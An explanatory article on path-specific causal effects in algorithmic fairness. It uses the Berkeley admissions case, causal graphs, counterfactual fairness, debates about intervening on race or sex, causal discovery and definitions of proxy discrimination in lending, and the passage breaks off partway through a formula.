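# Path-specific effects in fair prediction: separating direct, legitimate and proxy-mediated discrimination

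## Three routes from a protected attribute to a decision

In causal inference, a path-specific effect measures how much one variable changes another along chosen causal paths, excluding all others. In research on fair prediction, these paths run from a protected attribute, such as race or sex, to a decision or a model's prediction. Researchers use path-specific effects because a gap between groups can arise in several ways, and most people object to only some of them. An employer may mark women down for being women, fewer women may hold a qualification that the job needs, or the employer may select on something irrelevant to the job that happens to track sex. Each of these lowers the share of women hired, so the hiring rate alone does not show which of them caused the gap.

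### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard example in this literature is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analysed 12,763 applications to 101 departments, after allegations of bias. Berkeley had admitted 44 percent of men (3,738 of 8,442) and 35 percent of women (1,494 of 4,321). With a single admission rate for everyone, 277 more women would have got in, a shortfall far too large to be due to chance.

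Since the departments made most of the decisions, Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible for the shortfall of women. Among the 85 departments with usable figures, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Another six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64. Most of the overall shortfall of 277 women could not be traced to any department.

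The explanation lay in where people applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 percent of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and they generally applied more to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women admitted department by department and got 1,433. The departments had admitted 1,493, or 60 more. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, did a similar calculation for the six largest departments, where the raw admission rates were about 44 percent for men and 30 percent for women. They kept each department's admission rates for men and women but gave both sexes the same mix of departments. The overall rates became 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

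Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole", but not that women had been treated fairly. In their view, socialization and earlier schooling had "shunted" women toward fields that were more crowded, less well funded and often worse for employment.

### The graph and the three routes

Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, draw the case as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly causes, with no loops. Theirs has four variables: the applicant's sex (A), qualification (Q), choice of department (D) and the admission decision (Y). Sex affects which department people choose, and all three of the other variables can affect admission:

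A → D, D → Y, A → Y, Q → Y

Omitting an arrow is also an assumption. Leaving out the arrow from A to Q assumes that sex has no influence on qualification. Bickel and colleagues relied on a similar assumption, that the men and women applying to a given discipline were equally qualified. They conceded that it was false if taken broadly, because fewer women had the mathematical preparation that many fields required.

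A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point forward, from the protected attribute (A) to the decision (Y). This graph has two causal paths, A → Y and A → D → Y. Department choice (D) is a mediator because it lies between A and Y on the second path.

The path A → Y is the direct route. If it is present, a department can treat two equally qualified applicants differently because one is a woman. Chiappa and Isaac call this path "certainly" unfair, and it matches a familiar legal idea. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) cite a 1996 US federal appeals court opinion that the central question in an employment case is what the employer would have done "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had stayed the same.

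The path A → D → Y runs through a legitimate mediator, provided one accepts that people may choose their field and that some fields have fewer places per applicant. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls such a mediator a "resolving variable", meaning that the attribute influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory.

The remaining route runs through a proxy, a mediator whose use is objectionable because it stands in for the protected attribute. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which education is a legitimate ground for the decision, while a hobby mostly reveals the candidate's gender. Nothing in the Berkeley graph is as plainly irrelevant as a hobby, but department choice could become a proxy. Chiappa and Isaac imagine a college that lowers admission rates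 in the departments that women prefer, which would make the path through D unfair without changing any arrows in the graph.

The graph shows the routes, but people have to decide which are acceptable, and they disagree even about Berkeley. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, grant that applicants had some choice over where they applied, but point out that nobody chose the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of female role models in some professions. Chiappa and Isaac suggest that the path through department choice may be fair with respect to the college's responsibility but unfair with respect to society's.

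### From arrows to hypothetical changes

A graph shows which variables depend on which, without saying how. Structural equations fill this in. Each one computes a variable from its direct causes and from background factors, written U, that nobody recorded. For Berkeley they have the form

Q = f₁(U₁)

D = f₂(A, U₂)

Y = f₃(A, D, Q, U₃)

where U₂ might cover an applicant's interests and U₃ the chance events of a committee meeting. The functions can take any shape. If f₃ gives the same answer whatever the value of A, the direct route is absent.

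An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Sending every applicant to the English department regardless of preference would be an intervention on D. Looking only at people who applied to English is not an intervention, because they chose the department and may differ from other applicants in ways that also matter for admission. A potential outcome is the result under an intervention. We write Y(a) for the decision an applicant would receive if A had the value a. Each applicant has one potential outcome as a woman and another as a man, but the admissions record can contain only one of them, so any claim about what would have happened to the same person with a different sex rests partly on the assumed graph and equations.

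The usual threat to such statements is a hidden confounder, a common cause of two variables that creates an association between them even if neither affects the other. Soon after the Berkeley analysis, the statistician William Kruskal suggested to Bickel that something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the chance of admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) adds skill in the department's subject as another candidate. If only unusually able women applied to engineering, for instance, equal admission rates for men and women there would be a sign of discrimination against the women.

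Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the six largest departments while allowing for a hidden cause of this kind. They found that the figures comfortably satisfied certain inequalities that must hold if sex has no direct effect on admission. Because that result is compatible both with the university having ignored sex and with it having considered sex, they call the fairness of the 1973 decisions "undecidable" from these data. The usual interpretation of the Berkeley case, that the departmental figures show the committees did not discriminate, therefore holds only if nothing unrecorded influenced both where people applied and whether they got in.

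### Why group rates cannot separate the routes

The overall admission rate for women combines whatever arrives along every path, and very different universities can produce the same total. Bickel and colleagues invented one with two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare", and gave it two sets of admissions figures:

| | Machismatics: men | Machismatics: women | Social warfare: men | Social warfare: women | Overall: men | Overall: women |
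|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed departments | 200 of 400 | 100 of 200 | 50 of 150 | 150 of 450 | 250 of 550 (45%) | 250 of 650 (38%) |
| Departments biased in opposite directions | 250 of 400 | 50 of 200 | 0 of 150 | 200 of 450 | 250 of 550 (45%) | 250 of 650 (38%) |

When the departments are even-handed, the whole gap of seven percentage points comes from where people apply. When they are biased, machismatics admits men at two and a half times the rate for women and social warfare admits no men, yet the overall rates are identical. Adding up the expected number of women department by department would also miss the bias, because a shortfall of 50 in one department offsets a surplus of 50 in the other. Finding it requires looking at the departments separately, and knowing that department is the variable to look at is causal knowledge that cannot be learned from the admission rates.

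Conversely, confounding can mask a large effect, leaving the rates nearly equal. Nabi and Shpitser give an example in which the protected attribute is criminal conviction, since some US states forbid discrimination on that ground. Sex is a confounder in the example because it influences both who has a conviction and who gets hired. Half of the applicants are men.

| Applicants | Share of that sex | Chance of being hired |
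|---|---|---|
| Men with a conviction | 99% | 6% |
| Men without a conviction | 1% | 20% |
| Women with a conviction | 1% | 1% |
| Women without a conviction | 99% | 5% |

Without adjusting for sex, the two groups have almost the same hiring rate. People with convictions are nearly all men, so their rate is 0.99 × 6% + 0.01 × 1% = 5.95%. People without convictions are nearly all women, so their rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.15%. An auditor who looked only at these rates would, if anything, suspect a slight preference for people with convictions.

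Suppose an experimenter assigned convictions at random. Each group would then be half men and half women. The hiring rate would be 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.5% with a conviction and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% without one. A conviction cuts the chance of being hired by more than two-thirds for men and by four-fifths for women. The raw comparison hides this because the employer also favours men, and the men are the ones with convictions.

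This case is easy to correct by making the comparison within each sex, then averaging the results for the two sexes, weighted by their true proportions. This works because the example has only one confounder and the employer's records include it. Nabi and Shpitser warn that real records often lack the variable needed, and that the correct calculation can be much more complicated than a weighted average.

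### Counterfactual fairness, and why it is too strict here

One response to these difficulties is to forbid the protected attribute any influence at all. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for a person with attribute a and other recorded characteristics x,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. In words, the person's chance of each result must be the same in the actual world and in a world where the attribute had been different from the start, with all the consequences that would have followed. One sure way to comply is to use only variables that the attribute does not affect. Every causal path thus counts as unfair, including the one through department choice. A woman whom the English department turned down might, as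 a man, have applied to engineering and got in, and that possibility is enough to make her rejection unfair. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the Berkeley graph a counterfactually fair process must admit men and women at equal overall rates. The even-handed university in the table above would fail, although neither of its departments treated any applicant differently because of sex.

Kusner and colleagues recognize this difficulty in a supplement to their paper. They judge Berkeley's higher rejection rate among women acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department, though they stress in their 2018 paper how limited that control was. They then relax their definition so that it covers only the paths held to be unfair. The relaxed definition takes its current name from Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019). In her version, a decision about a female applicant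 is fair if it would have been the same had she been male along A → Y only, with her choice of department unchanged.

Applying this idea to a real decision starts with drawing a defensible graph, sorting its mediators into legitimate ones and proxies, and expressing the unfair paths as an effect that can be identified from the available data. The next step is to estimate that effect and use it to audit existing decisions or to build a predictor that blocks the unfair paths. Blocking those paths also has drawbacks, which are discussed last.

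## Drawing the causal graph and saying what a change of race or sex means

To apply the fairness test to Berkeley, the analyst has to say what the committee would have decided had a female applicant been male. "Had she been male" could mean that she was male from birth, that the committee believed she was male, or that the form carried a man's name. The analyst has to choose one meaning before drawing any arrows, because each goes with a different graph.

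### What is being changed

Take an employer who decides whether to hire someone (Y) after reading an application that lists the person's education (E). If the protected attribute (A) is race from birth, it comes before schooling and everything else on the application:

A → E, E → Y, A → Y

Education is a mediator here, so estimating the total effect of race requires letting education vary with race. Holding education constant would remove the part of the effect that passes through it.

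Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. The unit of study is then the employer, and the change happens when the employer forms a view of the applicant's race (P). By that time the applicant has finished school. With R for the applicant's own racial background, the graph becomes

R → E, R → P, E → Y, P → Y

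Education now lies on a side route that runs from P back to R and then forward through E to Y. It is no longer a mediator, because what the employer perceives cannot change the applicant's past schooling. The side route can make perceived race and hiring associated even if the employer ignores race. To isolate the effect of P, the analyst therefore has to hold education constant, whereas the first graph required not holding it constant.

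In an experiment, researchers can change a signal of race, such as the name on a résumé (N):

N → P, P → Y, E → Y

If researchers assign the names at random, nothing else influences N, and they don't need to adjust for education. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) describes the best-known study of this kind, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal and compared the groups' callback rates. Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) quotes Sen and Wasow's *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016) on why "signal" is a better word than "perception" for what such studies vary, because the researcher controls what the employer sees but not how the employer interprets it.

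The timing of the change also affects the graph. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a US government lawsuit against a North Carolina sheriff, in which an expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate the effect of being Latino on warnings, citations and arrests. If a deputy notices a driver's ethnicity before pulling the car over, the reason for the stop may result from that perception and so be a mediator. If the deputy notices only at the car window, the reason for the stop came first and the analyst can adjust for it. Similarly, according to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, while position in adulthood may mediate it.

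### The objection that race and sex are not separate causes

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, known for the slogan "No causation without manipulation", hold that a cause has to be something that could happen or not happen to the same unit. Being a given race from birth seems to fail this test. If Eddie Murphy had been born white, he would have had a different childhood, schooling and career by age 23, so nobody can describe a version of him who differs only in race. Judea Pearl, who developed the graphical approach to causation, and others usually reply that people can reason about an intervention even if nobody could carry it out, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) report in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*

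Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns what race is, not the practical difficulty of changing it. People can get around that difficulty, as Murphy did in a 1984 comedy sketch when he wore white make-up to see how New York treated a white man. As a social constructivist, she thinks that racial categories came out of historical practices such as slavery, colonization and segregation, and that social relations and meanings still make them what they are. A researcher who changes the name on a résumé changes a sign of race, and calling the result "the effect of race" treats race as nothing more than its signs.

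Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend this objection to causal graphs. Such graphs are modular, meaning that one structural equation can be replaced without changing the others. So an analyst can separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through department choice by changing sex in the equation for admission but not in the equation for department choice. But modularity requires sex and department choice to be distinct things connected by a causal mechanism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are constitutive of it, meaning that they are part of what makes sex the social category it is, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it.

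Their main illustration is religion. Suppose a graph has separate nodes for being Catholic and for attending Sunday Mass, and someone intervenes so that all Catholics go to synagogue on Saturdays instead. If the graph is modular, "Catholic" must keep its present meaning and all its other effects, which is hard to believe. They think the same goes for sex at Berkeley, because part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that people associate mathematics with men and encourage men to study it.

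They use attached earlobes to explain why this matters for fairness. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and perhaps wrong, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination distinctive, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools and families began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be wrong in a different way. So the arrow from sex to admission is objectionable partly because of the other arrows leaving sex, but the analysis treats these arrows as separate.

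The strength of this objection depends on the size of the imagined change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can alter a single person, since it is easy to picture a Catholic who never goes to Mass. Changing the sex on one application to Berkeley would leave mathematics as male as before, so the word "sex" keeps its ordinary meaning in the comparison. Their objection is stronger against a counterfactual about whole groups, such as one in which men and women apply to mathematics at the same rate, because such a society might attach a different meaning to sex. Even for a single application, though, they have a point about interpretation, since a measured direct effect does not explain why treating people differently by sex is worse than treating them differently by their earlobes.

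Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar position by going through the main theories of race. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists hold that race makes sense only in relation to a social hierarchy, so one cannot change race while holding that hierarchy fixed. The remaining theory, that race is a set of biological traits, would suit the counterfactual calculation, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard it as scientifically outdated. They want anyone who uses a sentence like "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" to state which theory of race it relies on and why they chose it, but they do not ask researchers to give up counterfactuals altogether.

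Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) applies the objection to path-specific effects. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, and the analyst needs to know who he would have been if he were white. One candidate is a white student at the same school with the same grades. A second attends the same school but has a 3.9, which adjusts for the gap between Black and white students there. A third attends a mostly white school nearby and has a 3.82, which adjusts for the national gap. These gaps are real, so the facts alone do not determine which counterpart is right.

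A detailed graph settles part of this. If the analyst counts the path from race through choice of school as unfair, the counterpart changes schools; otherwise he stays at the same one. But the graph does not determine whether to estimate the gap in grades from one school, a state or the whole country, and Jamal's result may depend on that choice. The essay also questions the purpose of the calculation, because people learn nothing new if it matches their moral judgment of the outcome, and otherwise they will relabel the paths until it does. The essay does allow that drawing a causal diagram might help public debate.

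### What the replies save and what they give up

Greiner and Rubin study a change in perceived race, which happens at a definite time and can be tested in an experiment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference, and note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone worse because of their race. This approach leaves out any effect of race or sex that came before the decision. At Berkeley, the graph would no longer include the path through department choice, since the committee's perception of an applicant's sex did not affect where she had applied. The analyst can still measure direct discrimination but has few mediators left to classify.

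Moving from race to perceived race does not fully escape the objection either. Kohler-Hausmann points out that it assumes that every decision-maker has the same discrete idea of "Black" and "white", that how they came to perceive the applicant's race makes no difference, and that one decision-maker's result does not depend on which applicants the others see. Kusner and colleagues defended counterfactual fairness in a similar way, saying that experimenters can intervene on "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this defence, arguing that people disagree about what race is, and so about what someone perceives when they perceive race.

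Sen and Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements, some of which researchers can manipulate. A graph drawn this way might replace the single node A with separate nodes for name, skin tone, dialect and neighbourhood. Sen and Wasow propose two research designs. One measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, as the résumé studies do. The other uses variation within a racial group to measure the effect of one element, for instance by comparing lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. This approach keeps causal claims well defined and accepts that race is a social construction, but it does not provide a single quantity called the effect of race. An employer might pass a test on names and fail one on dialect, and the method has no rule for combining the two results. A constructivist can also object that each element has its effect only because it belongs to the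 bundle.

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, explain that analysts can interpret regressions on race causally without imagining an intervention that changes race. They instead imagine intervening on a mediator, and ask how much of the gap between two groups would remain if, say, the disadvantaged group had the same distribution of childhood income as the other. This reading includes the indirect paths that Greiner and Rubin's leaves out, and it concerns something that a policy could change. It does not isolate the direct effect, because the remaining gap may include effects through other mediators that nobody recorded. The answer also depends on whether the analyst adjusts for early-life or later-life socioeconomic status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are unconvinced by counterfactuals of this kind because they do not see how a result about a society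 with equal neighbourhoods bears on whether a practice in the present one discriminates.

*Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causation often aren't met in the case of race. An auditor can follow that advice and still do useful work. A claim about how one employer reads applications needs only perceived race or a signal of it. A claim about schooling or neighbourhoods can use VanderWeele and Robinson's interpretation. Most path-specific methods use the full set of paths from birth to decision, which requires the strongest assumption, that race or sex is separable from its effects.

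### How detailed to make the graph

The Berkeley graph has four variables, but an employer's records may have dozens. With twenty variables there are 190 pairs, and the analyst would have to defend an arrow or the lack of one for each. The standard fairness model of Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim reduces this work by sorting the variables into four groups. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built software on it. The groups are the protected attribute (A), the confounders (Z), the mediators (W) and the outcome (Y), with these connections:

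A → W, A → Y, W → Y, Z → W, Z → Y, A ↔ Z

The double-headed arrow means that A and Z are associated through some cause outside the graph. The analyst doesn't need to draw the arrows within Z or within W. If no other hidden confounders connect the groups of variables, the analyst can use the observed data to divide a gap between demographic groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect through W and a remainder due to confounding. A later section examines this assumption.

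The model puts all mediators in W, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to separate legitimate mediators from proxies. If W contains both a job applicant's education and an irrelevant hobby, the indirect effect combines the effects through both in a single number. Berarducci and colleagues split this number by arranging the mediators from causally earlier to later and switching them one at a time from their values under one sex to their values under the other, recording how much each switch changes the outcome. Each mediator's share of the indirect effect can depend on the order. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another once the attribute and the confounders are fixed. In other cases the analyst has to know how the mediators affect each other, which the model was supposed to make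 unnecessary.

Sorting variables into Z and W also takes judgment. Berarducci and colleagues analysed the Adult data, a standard set of US census records, in two ways. They measured how much more likely women were than men to have an income of $50,000 or less.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders (Z) | Education | Household relationship, native country |
| Mediators (W) | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
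| Raw gap | about 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect of sex | about 16 points | −0.5 points |

In the first analysis, the direct effect of sex accounts for most of the gap. In the second, confounding accounts for 16.8 of the 17.4 points, nearly all of it through household relationship, and Berarducci and colleagues find no substantial discrimination. That conclusion is hard to accept, because treating household relationship as a confounder assumes that sex does not affect it. The variable has separate values for "husband" and "wife", and sex largely determines which of the two a married person is. If the analyst moved this variable to W, some of the gap that now counts as confounding could count as an effect of sex instead.

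The same question arises for education, in a milder form. Education can be a confounder if A is an employer's perception, because the schooling came first, but it is a mediator if A is sex from birth, because the schooling came later.

### Where the arrows come from

Analysts usually draw the arrows based on subject knowledge and the order of events. They can also use causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers a graph from the data. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line between any two that are statistically independent once certain others are held fixed. It then uses the pattern of independences to turn as many of the remaining lines as possible into arrows. Often it cannot orient them all. For example, if X affects Y only through M, then X and Y are independent once M is fixed, but they would also be independent if both arrows were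 reversed.

Another algorithm, GES, searches for the graph with the best statistical score. FCI resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves more arrows undecided. ICA-LiNGAM can orient more arrows by assuming that the relationships are linear and that the random variation does not follow a bell curve.

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues examined how much this choice matters for a fairness audit in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (March 2026). They used the records of 299 heart-failure patients and asked experts to draw a benchmark graph. ICA-LiNGAM's graph needed the fewest arrows added, removed or reversed to match the experts' graph, and it included the largest share of the experts' arrows. GES had the highest precision, which is the share of an algorithm's arrows that also appear in the experts' graph.

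Nagesh and colleagues then calculated the effects of the protected attribute from different graphs. The contribution of one mediator, ejection fraction (the share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat), differed by 1.2 percentage points between the original graph and a discovered one.

That difference led to different values of the fairness-utility ratio, which relates fairness to the predictive performance lost to achieve it. Two auditors with the same records could therefore report effects of different sizes without either making an arithmetical mistake.

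In *Causal Humility* (October 2026), Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues argued that a fairness claim should be trusted only as far as the evidence supports its causal graph. They ran three discovery algorithms on the Adult data to show how much the resulting graphs can differ. PC found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones, through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also found a direct path from sex to salary, but no path from race, direct or indirect. FCI found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status and left the roles of race, sex and age unresolved.

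Zanna and colleagues would conclude only that GES, with these variables, identified no path from race to salary. An auditor who had used only GES might overstate this result by reporting that race does not affect salary. The Adult data do not directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to schooling, so an algorithm cannot draw arrows through them.

They propose a "Causal Card", a document that accompanies an audit. It records the claim, the graph or graphs behind it, the main assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds up under plausible alternatives, and what the institution did in response. It also labels the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. In the card for the Adult data, they advise against using one algorithm's output to claim categorically that a discriminatory path does or does not exist.

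Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three graphs are equally plausible, and they have no general rule for deciding which alternatives should count. They also have not tested whether auditors would use the cards well. They warn that institutions can exploit uncertainty by playing it down to get a system approved or emphasizing it to delay a remedy, so they want to allow precautions in high-stakes cases even while the graph is disputed.

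## Sorting mediators into legitimate ones and proxies

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a statistical model, and everyone accepts the auditor's causal graph. The auditor still has to label each mediator as a fair basis for the score or as a proxy for race, and decide how to treat any mediators left unlabelled. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* gives two definitions of discrimination that make opposite assumptions about unlabelled mediators.

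### Suspect by default or accepted by default

A variable shows unresolved discrimination if it is not itself a resolving variable and at least one causal path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. This definition takes the sceptic's view that every path is objectionable until someone justifies a variable on it.

The other definition is of potential proxy discrimination. A variable shows this if it is not itself a proxy and at least one causal path from the protected attribute reaches it through a proxy. The paper calls this viewpoint "benevolent". It suits people who think that race or sex affects so much of a person's life that allowing only a few designated features would be too restrictive.

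The two can disagree about the same graph. Let the lender's model use an applicant's postcode (C), income (I) and the shops where the applicant spends money (S) to produce a score (Ŷ), and let race (A) affect all three:

A → C, A → I, A → S, C → I, C → Ŷ, I → Ŷ, S → Ŷ

The arrow runs from C to I because where people live affects which jobs they can reach. The auditor labels income as resolving and postcode as a proxy, and has no view about shopping.

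| Path | Sceptical presumption | Benevolent presumption |
|---|---|---|
| A → I → Ŷ | accept | accept |
| A → C → Ŷ | reject | reject |
| A → S → Ŷ | reject | accept |
| A → C → I → Ŷ | accept | reject |

Shopping has no label, so the default presumption applies. On the last path, race affects where people live, and their address limits their income. This path has two labels, because postcode is a proxy and income is a resolving variable. The sceptic accepts the path because a resolving variable excuses whatever came before it, while the benevolent observer rejects it because it passes through a proxy. The sceptic is therefore not always the stricter of the two, and anyone who labels income as resolving also excuses the effects of segregation on income.

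If the lender also gave the model each applicant's race, the graph would gain the arrow A → Ŷ. The sceptic would reject this path because it contains no resolving variable. It contains no proxy either, so the benevolent definition permits it. An auditor who starts from the benevolent presumption therefore needs a separate rule against using race directly.

Two special cases of the sceptic's definition resemble well-known statistical criteria. If there are no resolving variables, the definition forbids every causal path from race to the score. This is a causal counterpart of demographic parity, which requires scores to be statistically independent of race. If the only resolving variable is the outcome the model predicts, here whether the borrower repays, race may affect the score only through repayment. This is a causal counterpart of equalized odds, which requires scores to be independent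 of race among people with the same actual outcome.

These statistical criteria cannot replace the causal definition. The paper proves that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether a score shows unresolved discrimination, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables. This is because two graphs can generate the same joint distribution when only one of them contains an unjustified path.

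### Testing a proxy by intervention

A path through a proxy may have no overall effect on the score, which is why the paper calls the discrimination "potential". Its definition of actual proxy discrimination uses an intervention on the proxy. A score shows no proxy discrimination based on postcode if, for any two postcodes c and c′,

P(Ŷ | do(C = c)) = P(Ŷ | do(C = c′))

Here do(C = c) means giving every applicant the postcode c and letting everything that depends on the postcode change with it.

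Suppose that living in a rich postcode instead of a poor one raises a person's income by $4,000 a year, and that the score adds two points for every $1,000 of income. If the lender deletes the postcode from the model, moving an applicant from the poor postcode to the rich one would still raise their score by eight points, so the score fails the test. To pass, the lender would have to keep the postcode in the model and subtract eight points from applicants in rich postcodes, which cancels the effect through income. Deleting the proxy is enough when it affects none of the model's other features. A later section describes how to train a model under this constraint.

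Race does not appear in the equation and matters only as the reason for testing postcode rather than another variable. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining a change of race, because moving someone to another postcode is a fairly clear intervention. But the test does not measure race's effects through other variables, and its value as a test for racial discrimination depends entirely on the decision to label postcode a proxy.

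### What makes postcode a proxy

In that paper, a proxy is any descendant of the protected attribute (any variable the attribute affects, directly or indirectly) that people choose to label as one. The paper does not say what should justify the label. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys how computer scientists and lawyers use the word and finds that they mean several different things by it. For example, saying that postcode is a proxy for race in lending can mean that postcodes reveal race, which Tschantz calls "capacity", or that a particular model uses postcodes in place of race, which Tschantz calls "use".

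The simplest account of capacity is statistical association, and by that standard postcode is a proxy wherever housing is segregated. But the strength of an association depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is strongly associated with a protected attribute in the United States, not associated with it in Georgia, and strongly associated with it again in Atlanta, which leaves an employer in Atlanta unsure which figure to use. Association also counts too many features as proxies. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a genetic test for it is associated with race, but it would be odd to accuse a doctor who uses the test to predict the disease of using a proxy for race.

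Causal descent is a narrower criterion for proxies. Postcode is a descendant of race if race affects where people can live, for instance because landlords discriminate, but not if the two are associated only through a common cause, such as the region where a family's ancestors settled. Tschantz thinks this requirement excludes some obvious proxies. For example, an employer who wants workers with low healthcare costs might select people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs. Neither causes the other, but the willingness is still a proxy for low costs.

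Other writers define proxies by intention. Tschantz cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, for whom proxy discrimination means selecting one group "in order to reach another group". Redlining, in which lenders refused to serve neighbourhoods because of their racial composition, fits this description. On this view, whether a postcode is a proxy depends on why the lender included it in its model. The lender's intention may not match the effect, since it may try to exclude Black applicants and fail, or exclude many of them without meaning to.

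The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy if its usefulness comes at least partly from its association with the protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this idea with causal graphs. In one, a genetic mutation causes Huntington's disease and also leads people to join a patient support group. An insurer that uses group membership to predict medical costs is indirectly relying on the mutation. In another, an unobserved variable lies between the attribute and the outcome. If women drive more carefully than men and an insurer cannot observe careful driving, part-time work may predict fewer claims because more women than men work part-time.

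Weerts and colleagues contrast these with a hiring algorithm that judges applicants by their vocabulary. Suppose education widens people's vocabulary, improves their qualifications and makes them less religious. The algorithm will then disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education, not religion, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call vocabulary a proxy for religion.

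An invented example shows how this definition differs from the others. A lender receives equal numbers of applications from two postcodes, North and South. Three-quarters of the applicants from North are Black, as are one-quarter of those from South, and the rest are white. The default rate is 7 percent in North and 5 percent in South. At least two explanations fit these figures:

| Cause of the difference in default | Black, North | Black, South | White, North | White, South |
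|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited wealth, which differs by race | 8% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Job losses in North | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |

If inherited wealth causes the difference in default rates, postcode has no predictive value once the lender knows the applicant's race. Postcode is useful only because it indicates race, which in turn indicates wealth, so Prince and Schwarcz would call it a proxy. If the cause is instead a wave of job losses in North, race has no predictive value once the lender knows the postcode, and they would not call postcode a proxy. The association between postcode and race is the same in both cases, and so is any model that predicts default from postcode alone. Defining proxies by association or by causal descent would therefore give both cases the same label, while defining them by intention would require knowing why the lender uses postcode.

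Tschantz describes a test close to Prince and Schwarcz's idea. The auditor trains the model with and without race and checks whether it relies less on postcode when race is included. In the wealth case the model would drop postcode entirely, and in the job-loss case it would keep it. The test can mislead when two features predict equally well. Ridge regression, a common method that keeps coefficients small, may then give each half the weight, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

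Prince and Schwarcz's definition is the most informative of these for path-specific analysis, but it is also the hardest to apply, because it requires knowing what causes people to default as well as what causes the lender to refuse them. It also does not settle whether using postcode is acceptable. In the job-loss case, the lender would still refuse Black applicants more often, and someone could reasonably object to that without claiming that postcode stands in for race. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of related concerns and is not useful on its own for deciding which features to prohibit, since almost every feature is at least weakly associated with some protected attribute.

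### Measuring proxy capacity

Lenders still have to decide which features to put in their models, and many sort features using both statistics and judgment. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a uniform test of capacity and a way to reduce it. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test looks for the value or range of values of a feature where the protected group is most concentrated. It flags the feature if the group's share there is at least

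T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

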